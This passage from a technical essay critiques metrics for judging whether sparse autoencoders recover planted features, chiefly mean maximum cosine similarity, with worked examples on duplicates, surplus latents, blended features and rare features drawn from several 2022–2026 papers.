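A dictionary with twenty copies of one feature has a uniqueness of 1/20 = 0.05, and one with two copies of each of ten features has a uniqueness of 10/20 = 0.50. One minus the uniqueness is the share of latents whose closest feature already belongs to another latent. The table compares the measures on the dictionaries of twenty latents and on a dictionary with one latent per feature. The last row gives the share of latents that Choi and colleagues would count as neither dead nor duplicated.

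| Measure | 20 copies of one feature | 2 copies of each feature | 1 latent per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-to-learned score | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Learned-to-truth score | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MCC | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Feature uniqueness | 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Usable share (Choi and colleagues) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Of the measures here, only uniqueness and the usable share detect two copies of each feature. The usable share counts every copy as a duplicate, including the one a researcher would keep, so it cannot distinguish twenty copies of one feature from two copies of every feature.

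Uniqueness does not measure how close each match is. A latent with a cosine of 0.15 to its closest feature counts as much as one that matches exactly. At the benchmark's recommended size, 4,096 random latents would have about 3,620 different closest features, for a uniqueness of about 0.88 (own calculation, assuming that each feature is equally likely to be the closest). High uniqueness is therefore not evidence of recovery unless MCC or MMCS is also high.

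Uniqueness also cannot exceed G/J when there are more latents than features. With 4,096 latents and 512 planted features, as in Conjecture's wide dictionaries, the maximum is 0.125, whether the surplus latents are copies or match nothing. Uniqueness doesn't show how the copies are distributed among features either. With ten features, eleven latents for one and one for each of the other nine would give 0.50, the same as two for each. Counting the latents that match each feature above a stated cosine would show the distribution, and the counts can be taken from the cosines already computed.

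### Matched scores in 2026

Later papers have adopted one-to-one matching. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) used the MCC on SynthSAEBench as one of two standards for judging tests designed for real language models. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders, with five designs at seven sparsity levels, and checked whether the tests ranked them in the same order as their known quality. One reference case used the first 4,096 planted features as its dictionary, so its MCC was 1.00. All 35 autoencoders had 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, so the matching scored every latent, including any copies.

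In October 2026, Choi and colleagues also used matched cosines but called the score decoder cosine similarity. They used MCC for the correlation between the activations of matched latents, so MCC values from different papers may measure different things. On synthetic data with equally frequent features in 768 dimensions, the matched cosine of a TopK autoencoder fell from 0.98 with about 3,000 planted features to 0.18 with about 12,000. Random directions would get about 0.14 on MMCS (own calculation), which is barely below 0.18.

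Their CLIP results also show that matching can hide duplicates when both dictionaries are learned. The version with 5,564 duplicates had a matched cosine of 0.85 between random starts, compared with 0.78 for the version with one duplicate. After they removed duplicates, the score fell for the version that had 5,564 and stayed high for the other. Duplicates cannot raise the score this way when the reference is a set of planted features, because that set contains each feature only once.

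## Surplus latents that match no true feature

A dictionary wider than the planted set can contain latents that resemble no planted feature. Like duplicates of latents that do match one, these have no effect on MMCS.

### Where they drop out of the sum

MMCS has one term for each of the G planted features, and each term uses only the latent closest to that feature. At most G latents therefore contribute to the score, however wide the dictionary is. With 4,096 latents and 512 planted features, at least 3,584 latents contribute nothing. Changing their directions would not change the score unless one of them came closer to a feature than that feature's current best match.

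The activations of surplus latents don't affect the score either, because the formula uses only directions. A surplus latent can be dead, respond to noise, or be active on every input. A dictionary of 512 correct latents gets the same score as one with those 512 latents and thousands of false ones.

Conjecture left them out deliberately, so that MMCS could compare sets of different sizes.

### The width sweep of 2022

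Conjecture's test of different widths depends on this property. Almost all of the 512 planted features were recovered with anywhere from 512 to 4,096 latents, and MMCS declined only slowly as the width increased.

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge concluded that the autoencoder seemed robust to overparameterization. If extra latents do no harm, an experimenter who doesn't know the number of features can err on the side of a larger dictionary and still expect to find the features. The only drawback of extra width they mentioned was the added computation.

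The score must have declined slowly because the wider autoencoders learned some of the planted directions less accurately, perhaps because their penalty was weaker. An accumulation of false latents cannot explain the decline, since extra latents alone cannot lower the score.

The sweep supports the claim that the wide dictionaries contained the planted directions. But MMCS does not indicate whether a particular latent from such a dictionary is a planted feature.

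Conjecture's 2022 report counted dead latents and proposed estimating the number of features in a real network from the dictionary width at which they first appear. This works only if surplus latents die. If they stay alive, a dictionary that already has more latents than the network has features will still look too small.

That may have happened on the small language model in the same report. Even the largest dictionaries had no dead latents, which Conjecture took as very weak evidence that a model with a 256-dimensional internal state had more than 100,000 features. The report also considered that the dictionaries might have been large enough and that something else, such as noise in the data, kept latents from dying. In that case, many of the supposed features would have been spurious. Sharkey later regretted giving a number because he felt many people had read too much into it.

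### One real latent in eight

Suppose that a dictionary of 4,096 latents contains all 512 planted features exactly, and that the other 3,584 latents are spurious, with random directions. The truth-to-learned score is 1.00. For the learned-to-truth score, each spurious latent contributes the chance level for 512 random features in 256 dimensions, which is 0.189:

(512 × 1 + 3,584 × 0.189) / 4,096 = 0.29

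Only one latent in eight matches a planted feature. Someone who examines ten latents at random will find 1.25 planted features on average, with a 26% chance of finding none. With 1,024 latents the learned-to-truth score would be 0.59, and with 2,048 it would be 0.39, while the truth-to-learned score would be 1.00 throughout (own calculations, as are all later figures from this example).

The effect of the spurious latents also depends on how often they are active. An input in the 2022 data contains five planted features on average. If each spurious latent is active on one input in a thousand, about 3.6 of them are active on an average input, making up 42% of the active latents. If each is active on one input in 100,000, they make up less than 1%, and someone looking at the latents active on a given input will rarely see one.

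Nobody has shown that the 2022 dictionaries looked like this. Their surplus latents were probably some mixture of dead latents, copies and spurious ones.

### The case for ignoring them

The main argument for ignoring surplus latents is that MMCS then measures what the 2022 experiment was meant to test. Conjecture wanted to know whether a simple autoencoder could find planted features at all, and even thousands of spurious latents would not mean that it couldn't.

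Dead latents never activate, so they can't mislead anyone who studies the network through the autoencoder. But they still count towards the learned-to-truth score when it is taken over all latents. If the 3,584 surplus latents in the example are dead and have random directions, that score is still 0.29. Choosing between autoencoders by this score would therefore favour one that turns its unneeded latents into copies over one that leaves them unused.

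The strongest evidence for training wide dictionaries comes from signal processing. Sulam, You and Zhu (2020), in *Recovery and Generalization in Over-Realized Dictionary Learning*, studied dictionaries with more atoms than the data require. They needed a measure that could compare sets of different sizes, and chose one that finds the closest learned atom to each true atom, squares the distance between them, and averages over the true atoms. A sign flip doesn't count as an error. For atoms of length 1, this equals

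2 × (1 − MMCS)

with absolute cosines (own derivation). They note that a small distance means close recovery of the true atoms, irrespective of any extra ones.

In one experiment, the data came from 70 planted atoms in 50 dimensions, with three active in each sample, and dictionaries of 70 to 500 atoms were learned from only 300 samples. Wider dictionaries recovered the true atoms better until there were too many atoms for the amount of data, and then recovery became worse. More training data reduced this problem.

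A wider dictionary has more chances to come close to each true atom by luck, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that training improved. Sulam and colleagues also trained wide dictionaries and kept only the 70 atoms that the training samples used most. These pruned dictionaries were considerably better than dictionaries trained with 70 atoms from the start. Since both had the same width and the selection didn't use the true atoms, extra chances to match cannot explain the gain.

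It is less clear why width helps. With more starting directions, it is more likely that one begins near each true atom, but that apparently doesn't explain all of the benefit. When Sulam and colleagues retrained from only the starting directions of the atoms they had kept, the results got worse. The discarded atoms seem to have helped the others during training.

The discarded atoms were mostly false. In a dictionary of 100 atoms, each learned atom was either very close to a true atom or clearly far from all of them, and the close ones were used much more often. The one-way distance could therefore be low even when many atoms were false, but most of the false atoms could be removed by discarding those that were rarely used.

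That method may not transfer to autoencoders trained on more realistic data. Sulam and colleagues chose the active atoms uniformly, so every true atom was equally common. If some features are hundreds of times rarer than others, as in SynthSAEBench, their latents are rarely active, and keeping only the most active latents would discard them. It would also keep a spurious latent that is active on every input. The experimenter also has to decide how many latents to keep. Sulam and colleagues found that usage of the least-used atom dropped sharply once the dictionary exceeded 70 atoms. Such a drop might reveal the true number of atoms, but it too depends on the true atoms being about equally common.

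### Where ignoring them misleads

Choosing a dictionary's width by MMCS is risky because the score does not penalize latents that match no true feature. In the example, dictionaries with 512 and 4,096 latents both score 1.00, so MMCS does not favor the smaller one, even though it is the better choice for a researcher who wants the most reliable latents.

The same problem affects comparisons between designs with different widths. Suppose one autoencoder has 512 latents, each at a cosine of 0.95 with a different planted feature, and another is the dictionary with 512 exact latents and 3,584 spurious ones. The second has the higher MMCS, 1.00 against 0.95. The first scores at least 0.95 in the learned-to-truth direction, while the second scores 0.29. Which one is better depends on whether the user can find the good latents. Comparing designs of equal width doesn't fully solve the problem, because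 they can still have very different numbers of live latents.

Ignoring surplus latents is least appropriate when researchers interpret latents one by one. On a real network, they usually take a latent, look at the inputs that activate it, and describe what those inputs have in common. A high MMCS on planted data shows that the method can produce latents worth describing, but not what fraction of its latents are worth describing.

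### A recovery rate with the same gap

Counting recovered features instead of averaging cosines doesn't penalize surplus latents either. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) defines the MCS of a latent as its cosine with the closest planted feature, and the feature recovery rate as the share of planted features that have at least one latent within a threshold. The recovery rate is recall at a fixed cut-off, so latents that aren't needed to recover a feature don't affect it.

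They derive the threshold from the planted features. They find the smallest angle between any two features, and count a latent as aligned with a feature if the angle between them is at most a third of that:

threshold = cos(⅓ × smallest angle between two planted features)

Under this rule, no latent can match two features separated by at least the smallest angle. Any cutoff below half that angle would ensure this, so a third is stricter than necessary. The paper's only explanation is that this choice was useful.

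In one of the experiments, which has 4,096 random features in 128 dimensions, the closest pair is about 64° apart. This gives a threshold of about 21°, or a cosine of 0.93 (own calculation). With this threshold, a dictionary of 16,384 random latents would have a recovery rate of practically zero, even though its MMCS would be about 0.34.

One weakness of the rule is that the closest pair of features sets the threshold for every feature, so a single pair with a cosine of 0.9 would raise it to 0.989 (own calculation). Random features also lie closer together in fewer dimensions, so experiments with different dimensions measure recovery against different thresholds. The recovery rate ignores sign, while the smallest angle takes it into account. One latent could therefore match two features that point in nearly opposite directions, although random features in 128 dimensions practically never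 do.

In that experiment, Chen and colleagues trained autoencoders with 16,384 latents on the 4,096 features. Their own method adjusts each latent's bias until the latent is active on a chosen share of the inputs. It recovered nearly all the features, about as many as TopK did.

Since each recovered feature needs its own latent, the share of latents that match some feature is at least

recovery rate × G / J

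or about a quarter here (own derivation). It could also be 100%, if the other 12,288 latents were all copies. The recovery rate cannot narrow this range.

Chen and colleagues also measured how active the latents were. With their method, about three latents were active per input, the same as the number of planted features in each sample. The frequently active latents were the ones that matched planted features, and the rest were largely inactive. These activity measurements, rather than the recovery rate, suggest that the surplus latents were mostly harmless.

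The comparison runs used TopK with k from 3 to 125. If 60 latents are active on an input with three features, at least 57 of them must be copies, partial matches or false positives (own calculation). These would not lower the recovery rate as long as each feature had one closely matching latent somewhere in the dictionary.

The paper's theorem has the same limitation. It guarantees that, under certain conditions, every planted feature gets at least one latent of its own that points almost exactly along it. The proof relies on so many random starting directions that some latent begins well aligned with each feature. For 384 features, three active at a time and a target activity of 1%, the width formula gives about 384 million latents (own calculation). The theorem guarantees a match for only 384 of them, or one in a million.

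The experiments succeeded with far fewer latents than the proof requires. Chen and colleagues attribute this to an interaction that the proof leaves out. Once a latent has learned a feature, the reconstruction contains that feature, so the remaining error no longer moves other latents towards it. This makes copies less likely but leaves the surplus latents with no true feature to learn.

### Reporting the surplus

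The simplest remedy is to report the score in both directions. This works better after dropping dead latents, which otherwise affect the learned-to-truth score in the same way as live spurious ones. The table adds different kinds of surplus latents to the 512 exact latents from the earlier example.

| The other 3,584 latents | MMCS | Learned-to-truth, all latents | Learned-to-truth, live latents | Live latents near no feature |
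|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (width 512) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Dead, random directions | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Live, random directions | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 87.5% |
| Exact copies | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |

The last column, the share of live latents that are false, is the most directly useful for interpreting individual latents. An average MCS of 0.29 over live latents doesn't show how many are false, since every latent could have an MCS of 0.29. Calculating the share requires a cut-off, which can be taken from the chance distribution. With 512 random features in 256 dimensions, only about one of 3,584 random latents would have an MCS above 0.3. Live latents below 0.3 are therefore no closer to a planted feature than chance would make them. Those between 0.3 and a strict recovery threshold need a separate count because they may be partly right.

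None of these columns separates copies from a clean dictionary, so a wide dictionary also needs a measure of uniqueness.

For real language models, which have no planted features, Chen and colleagues train several autoencoders from different random starts and compute the share of latents in the first that have a close match in all the others. Because many latents are rarely active, they also compute this share for only the latents with the strongest peak activations. This restriction is reasonable, but a high share among those latents is little evidence about the rest, so any report of the share has to include the selection rule.

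Comparing directions cannot detect a latent that is active on the wrong inputs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report precision and recall over inputs, which can detect such a latent. They combine the two in the F1 score (the harmonic mean) and average it over all latents. If a latent is active on every input and its closest feature is present on 1% of them, it has perfect recall but a precision of 0.01, so its F1 is 0.02 even if its direction is exactly right (own calculation).

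In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments, the best autoencoders, which used the Matryoshka design, had an average F1 of about 0.88. Supervised detectors, trained with the correct answers for the 4,096 most common features, reached 0.97. If spurious latents score close to zero, at most about 12% of the latents in the best autoencoders can be spurious (own calculation). The Matryoshka design did worse when few latents were active at a time, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute mainly to dead latents. Dead latents can therefore change an average over latents even when the quality of the live ones stays the same.

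Korznikov and colleagues avoid most of this problem by giving their autoencoders exactly as many latents as planted features and matching the average number of active latents to the true average number of active features. At equal width, an MMCS of 1 rules out spurious latents, because each feature needs its own latent. At a lower score, some latents may be spurious, and each one takes the place of a latent that could have matched a feature.

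## Merged, missed and half-recovered features behind one average

Suppose that a feature the autoencoder has missed still has an MCS of 0.2 by chance. A dictionary that contains half of the planted features exactly and misses the rest has an MMCS of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. A dictionary that recovers none of the features closely also has an MMCS of about 0.6 if the closest latent to every feature is 53° away, because the cosine of 53° is about 0.6.

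### The distribution behind the mean

Soon after Conjecture's 2022 report appeared, a reader asked for histograms of the individual MCS values, especially where the average was middling. The plots didn't show whether all features were somewhat represented or some were represented well and others not at all. Sharkey replied that histograms would be interesting, and that Trenton Bricken had ideas for metrics that captured this better.

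The mean MCS gives only upper and lower bounds on the share of features that reach a given threshold. If every MCS lies between a floor b and 1, and the mean is m, the share with an MCS of at least t is between (m − t)/(1 − t) and (m − b)/(t − b), with negative values set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1. The table uses b = 0.2 and t = 0.95 (own calculations).

| MMCS | Smallest possible share at 0.95 or above | Largest possible share |
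|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0% | 27% |
| 0.60 | 0% | 53% |
| 0.80 | 0% | 80% |
| 0.90 | 0% | 93% |
| 0.98 | 60% | 100% |

An MMCS of 0.90 can occur when no feature reaches a maximum cosine similarity of 0.95 or when almost all of them do. At least one feature is guaranteed to exceed 0.95 only if the MMCS itself does.

Counting the features above a single similarity threshold also loses information, because the features below the threshold could be at chance level or just under the threshold. A histogram of each feature's maximum cosine similarity shows both the share recovered and the near misses, using values already computed for the mean.

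The histogram still doesn't show why a value is middling. An MCS of 0.71 can come from a latent halfway between two perpendicular features, or from one tilted 45° away from a single feature in a random direction. The latent's second-highest cosine distinguishes the two cases. It is also 0.71 for the halfway latent, but would be only about 0.13 for the randomly tilted one with 512 features in 256 dimensions (own calculation).

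### When a blend scores higher than a correct latent

Latents that merge several features are a particular problem for MMCS, because a merged latent can raise the score above what a correct one would give. Take two perpendicular planted features f₁ and f₂, and suppose only one latent is available for both. If it points along f₁, then f₁ has an MCS of 1 and f₂ has to make do with the chance level, about 0.19 for 512 latents in 256 dimensions. The mean is 0.59. If the latent is instead

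w = (f₁ + f₂)/√2

it has a cosine of 0.71 with both features, and the mean is 0.71. The other scores discussed so far rank the two latents the other way round (own calculations).

| | Latent exactly on f₁ | Equal blend of f₁ and f₂ |
|---|---|---|
| MMCS | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Learned-to-truth score | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| One-to-one matched score | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Share of features at 0.95 or above | 50% | 0% |

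The same holds for larger groups. An equal blend of k perpendicular features has a cosine of 1/√k with each, so the cosines add up to √k. No other direction gives a larger sum, because the sum is the dot product of the latent with f₁ + … + f_k, a vector of length √k. A latent exactly on one of the features gives a sum of 1 + (k − 1)c, where c is the chance level. The blend therefore has the higher score whenever

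√k < 1/c − 1

With c at 0.19, this holds for blends of up to 18 features. The blend's advantage in the sum is largest at seven features, where the blend averages 0.38 and the correct latent 0.31 (own derivation). The blend has the higher average even though seven features at 0.38 would look like poor recovery in a histogram and a researcher could not use the blend to detect any of them.

If a latent aligned with f₁ tilts towards f₂, its cosine with f₁ falls at once, but its cosine with f₂ doesn't affect the score until it exceeds the chance level. The tilt therefore lowers MMCS slightly up to about 12° and raises it beyond that, with a maximum at 45° (own calculation).

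Blending features raises the score only when usable latents are scarce. If a dictionary has one exact latent per feature, it scores 1, and any blend lowers that score. But a dictionary with at least as many latents as features can still have too few usable ones, for instance because many are dead or duplicates.

### Blending in trained autoencoders

Autoencoders do learn such mixtures, for reasons unrelated to MMCS. *Sparse but Wrong*, a 2025 paper by the two researchers who later built SynthSAEBench, traces them to the sparsity setting. Researchers usually treat the average number of active latents, called L0, as a free choice, and compare designs by how well they reconstruct at each L0. The paper claims that L0 has a correct value, equal to the average number of features present, and that a lower setting makes an autoencoder mix features that tend to occur together.

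The smallest experiment has five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions, each present on 40% of inputs, so two are present on average. One of them, f₀, tends to occur with each of the other four, which are otherwise unrelated. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions. Another, with an L0 of 1.8, started at the exact solution but moved away from it during training. Its latents for the other four features each acquired a positive component of f₀ but none of one another. When the experimenters made f₀ less likely to occur with the other four, the same latents acquired a negative component of f₀.

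Starting an autoencoder at the correct solution is a good control, because one that starts at random might end up with mixtures just by getting stuck on the way. If training moves the autoencoder away from the correct solution, the loss must be lower elsewhere.

To see where the lower loss comes from, suppose only one latent may be active, and f₀ and f₁ are both present at strength 1. A latent exactly along f₁ leaves an error of 1, because f₀ is missing from the reconstruction. Tilting the latent 10° towards f₀ reduces the error to 0.66 and adds an error of only 0.03 on inputs where f₁ occurs alone (own calculation). The more often the two features occur together, the more the tilt reduces the total loss. The cosine between the tilted latent and f₁ is still 0.985.

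A larger experiment used 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations, decreasing frequencies and a stated average of 11 present at once. With L0 set to 11, the autoencoder learned the true features. With an L0 of 5, every latent was affected, and those for the most common features were especially bad. With an L0 of 18, some latents were degenerate mixtures, but many were still correct. The paper also built an autoencoder from the true features and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, against 2.73 for the trained autoencoder with the wrong latents, so choosing between them by reconstruction would have meant rejecting the correct dictionary. At an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained autoencoders explained more than twice as much variance as the correct one.

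*Sparse but Wrong* measured the damage by plotting the cosine of every latent with every planted feature instead of using MMCS. In this grid, a correct dictionary shows only one bright cell per latent. The grid suits the problem better than an average of maxima because it shows which latents are contaminated, with which feature, and with which sign. For example, if four latents each contain their own feature plus 0.3 of f₀, and a fifth is exactly f₀, the MMCS is 0.97 (own calculation). It is the same if the four f₀ components are −0.3.

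The grid is this easy to read only because the planted features are all perpendicular. In superposition, even an exact latent for one feature has nonzero cosines with that feature's neighbours, so the cosines produced by a mixture are harder to distinguish from those due to overlap between the planted features. With thousands of features, the grid would also be too large to inspect by eye.

The paper also describes a way to detect mixing without planted features. A latent that represents a single feature should have almost no projection on inputs that lack the feature, while a mixed latent projects on inputs that contain any of its components. The experimenters ranked the projections of all latents on a batch of inputs and took a value some way down the ranking, among latents that should be inactive. In the larger experiment, this value was lowest at the true L0 of 11. The average cosine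 between pairs of latents also worked. On the language model Gemma 2, the L0 chosen this way matched the L0 that gave the best results in tests of whether a few latents can detect a known concept. This makes it more plausible that mixing also occurs in real networks, though nobody can check the directions there.

### Common and rare features

An average can also hide missed features. Korznikov and colleagues examined which features autoencoders miss. They argued that earlier tests were too easy because most planted only about twice as many features as dimensions, whereas dictionaries for language models often have 32 or more latents per dimension. Readers had made a similar complaint about Conjecture's experiment in 2022, and Sharkey agreed that stronger interference was the right regime for real networks.

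Their own test used 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time, and autoencoders with the correct width and sparsity setting. They counted a feature as recovered if its MCS was above 0.8, compared with a chance level of about 0.35 at this size.

With equally common features, BatchTopK and JumpReLU autoencoders explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. The Matryoshka design recovered one feature (0.03%), while TopK recovered 99.9%. Rarity can't explain the failures, since no feature was rarer than another. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that an autoencoder can reconstruct the data well using directions other than the planted features.

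A threshold of 0.8 is lenient, and in 100 dimensions it doesn't rule out merged latents. If two features have a cosine of at least 0.28 with each other, a latent halfway between them has a cosine of at least 0.8 with both. The average feature in this experiment has about seven neighbours that close (own calculation). Such a lenient threshold makes the near-zero counts more striking, but the 99.9% for TopK shows only that its MMCS was at least about 0.80.

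In the version with unequal frequencies, the most common features appear in about 6% of inputs and the rarest in about three in a million. BatchTopK recovered 297 features (9%), JumpReLU 225 (7%) and TopK 43%, and nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. Matryoshka recovered slightly more of the moderately common features than BatchTopK and JumpReLU, but missed some of the most common ones. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka each explained about 71% of the variance.

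The distribution of feature frequencies explains much of the apparent contradiction between the recovery and variance numbers. If each autoencoder had recovered exactly the most common features, the 297 that BatchTopK recovered would account for about 60% of feature occurrences in the data, and the 43% that TopK recovered would account for about 99% (own calculations from the stated distribution). An autoencoder can therefore miss nine in ten features and still have a correct latent for most of those present in a typical input.

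MMCS would register only the misses, because it weights all features equally. An alternative is to weight each MCS by the feature's frequency pᵢ:

weighted MMCS = (p₁MCS₁ + … + p_G MCS_G) / (p₁ + … + p_G)

If BatchTopK's 297 features were exact matches and the rest were at chance level, ordinary MMCS would be 0.41 and weighted MMCS would be 0.74 (own calculation).

The unweighted mean suits someone who wants a complete inventory of features or is looking for rare ones, such as a behaviour that a network shows only in unusual circumstances. A frequency-weighted mean could stay high even if every rare feature were missing, but it makes more sense for describing what a network does on ordinary inputs. Neither mean distinguishes a fault in the method from a shortage of data. A feature that appears once in 300,000 inputs may be missing from the dictionary because the autoencoder has seen too few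 examples of it. A plot of MCS against frequency shows how rare features must be before recovery fails.

Korznikov and colleagues state in the abstract of the paper's February 2026 version that autoencoders recover only 9% of the true features, although that version's appendix already included the TopK results. In the abstract in the ICML 2026 programme, they limit the claim to three of four designs, with 7–9% recovery.

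The February version also called TopK's success an artefact of the simple setting, because on a real language model a TopK autoencoder with frozen random parts did about as well as a trained one. That argument is weak because the language model comparison used tests such as reconstruction and probing, which don't measure recovery of known directions. The comparison therefore can't explain why TopK recovers planted features so much better than BatchTopK. TopK also did best on SynthSAEBench, whose data include correlated features and hierarchies.

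### SynthSAEBench and the missing width

A later version of the paper adds results on SynthSAEBench, using MMCS to measure recovery. Korznikov and colleagues used the same four designs with two sparsity settings.

| | Explained variance, 20 active | MMCS, 20 active | Explained variance, 100 active | MMCS, 100 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
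| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

The paper takes this as confirmation that recovery can be poor even when explained variance is high. BatchTopK with 100 active latents and TopK with 20 explain almost the same share of the variance, but MMCS is 0.489 for BatchTopK and 0.644 for TopK. Within each sparsity setting, however, the designs rank in nearly the same order by explained variance as by MMCS.

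Every design scores higher with 100 active latents than with 20, although the benchmark has 34 features present on average. This fits *Sparse but Wrong*, where setting this number too low damaged every latent, while setting it too high left many intact. The table has no run at 34, so it doesn't show whether the correct setting would have scored higher than either.

Judging the scores requires knowing how many latents the autoencoders had, which the paper doesn't state for SynthSAEBench. The standard benchmark has 16,384 planted features in 768 dimensions. The appendix refers to the hyperparameters of the main experiment, which, taken literally, means 3,200 latents. But that number was chosen to match the number of planted features in the main experiment, and matching it here would mean 16,384 latents. The recommended number for the benchmark is 4,096. It is also slightly uncertain whether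 the score is averaged over true features or over latents. The paper describes it as the mean maximum cosine similarity "between true and learned features", though its formula for the main experiment takes the maximum over latents for each true feature.

Width matters because a dictionary with fewer latents than features can't score 1. With J exact and different latents, and c as the chance level for J directions, the limit is

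ceiling for unblended latents = J/G + (1 − J/G) × c

For 4,096 latents, c is 0.13 and the ceiling is 0.35. The earlier bound of 0.36 was higher because it matched each missed feature to its nearest neighbour among all the planted features, not only those in the dictionary. A dictionary can exceed this ceiling by blending features. If the latents divide the features into equal groups and each latent is an equal blend of one group, every feature has an MCS of about √(J/G), because random features in 768 dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The table gives the ceiling and the blended MCS for the benchmark's planted features (own calculations).

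| Latents (J) | All latents exact | All latents equal blends |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 3,200 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| 4,096 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 8,192 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| 16,384 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At the recommended width, a dictionary in which every latent is correct has an MMCS of 0.35, and one in which every latent merges four features has an MMCS of 0.50. An experimenter who chose between them by MMCS would pick the one with no correct latents. One-to-one matching gives the correct dictionary about 1.00 and the merged one about 0.50.

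The ceiling also narrows down the missing width. All eight scores in the paper are above 0.30, the ceiling for 3,200 exact latents, and six are above 0.35. Latents that blend features could explain some of these scores, but not the highest. The closest pair of planted features in the benchmark should have a cosine of about 0.2. If no pair is much closer than that, 4,096 latents can score at most about 0.63, however they blend features, and a score of 0.825 requires at least about 9,800 latents (own derivation).

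So either the TopK autoencoder had far more latents than the benchmark recommends, or the average was over latents instead of planted features. Most likely, the autoencoder had 16,384 latents and the average was over planted features, as in the main experiment. The chance level is 0.14 in both cases, so the corrected scores of 0.20 to 0.80 given earlier don't change. Even with that setup, an MMCS of 0.825 could mean that anywhere from about an eighth of the features to all of them reached the main experiment's 0.8 threshold. For Matryoshka's 0.309, at most about a quarter did (own calculations).

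Matryoshka comes last here, but it had the best latents in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments on the same benchmark. They used 4,096 latents, with 15 to 45 active at a time, and a one-to-one matched score. They did not include plain TopK in that comparison. Because the setups differ so much, the two results don't contradict each other, but neither supports a general ranking of designs.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose a narrow dictionary knowing that it encourages mixing. With too few latents, an autoencoder reduces its reconstruction error by letting each latent carry parts of features that have no latent of their own. They regard this mixing as a problem for better designs to solve, not as a flaw in the test. That position makes sense with their matched score but would not with MMCS, because solving the problem could lower the MMCS.

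In an online discussion of the benchmark, an experimenter reported training only a decoder of width 4,096, with the true activations supplied, and getting a matched score of about 0.87. This is a single number from a comment, but it suggests that a narrow decoder learns mixed directions even without encoder errors.

### Correct directions and wrong activations

Even a perfect set of decoder directions doesn't show whether each latent activates when its feature is present, because activation depends on the encoder. In the extreme case, a latent is dead and never activates, even if its decoder direction matches a feature exactly.

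Less extreme versions of this occur in training. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied how much a feature's strength differs across the inputs that contain it. More variation improved the match between decoder directions and planted features for every design. It also made every design worse at activating its latents on the right inputs, which a score based on directions would not measure. Their explanation is that strong occurrences make a direction easier to find, while weak ones are hard to tell apart from the overlap of other features.

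Activations can also be useful when the decoder directions are not learned. Korznikov and colleagues tested on Gemma 2 whether the single best latent could detect concepts such as the sentiment or language of a text. With about 225 latents active, a BatchTopK autoencoder with random, frozen decoder directions reached an accuracy of 0.70, the same as a fully trained one. This is weak evidence that the frozen autoencoder had found the concepts because, as they point out, some of the tens of thousands of latents will correlate with any given concept by chance. It does show that a test of activations and a test of directions can give very different results for the same dictionary.

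An experiment posted on an online forum in July 2026 tested for the mismatch directly. Its author rebuilt the small networks of *Toy Models of Superposition* and trained autoencoders on their activity, some with an L1 penalty and some with TopK. The author then switched latents off or amplified them to see whether this affected the matching feature. Cosine similarity and the specificity of the effect had a correlation of 0.657. But in a deliberately weak configuration, 17 of the 22 matched features had a latent that never activated when the feature was present on its own, and one of those latents had a cosine of 0.92 with its feature. In the best configuration, a TopK autoencoder with four active latents, this happened for 2 of 22.

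This is one person's unreviewed experiment on very small networks, and the most dramatic number comes from an autoencoder chosen to be bad. Presenting features one at a time may also exaggerate the problem, since an autoencoder trained on combinations could have thresholds suited to combinations. The rate of 2 in 22 comes from too small a sample to show how common the failure is in well-trained autoencoders. The case at 0.92 still shows that a latent can have a high cosine with a planted feature without reliably detecting it. The code is public, and anyone with planted data can run the basic check by recording how often each feature's closest latent is active when the feature is present.
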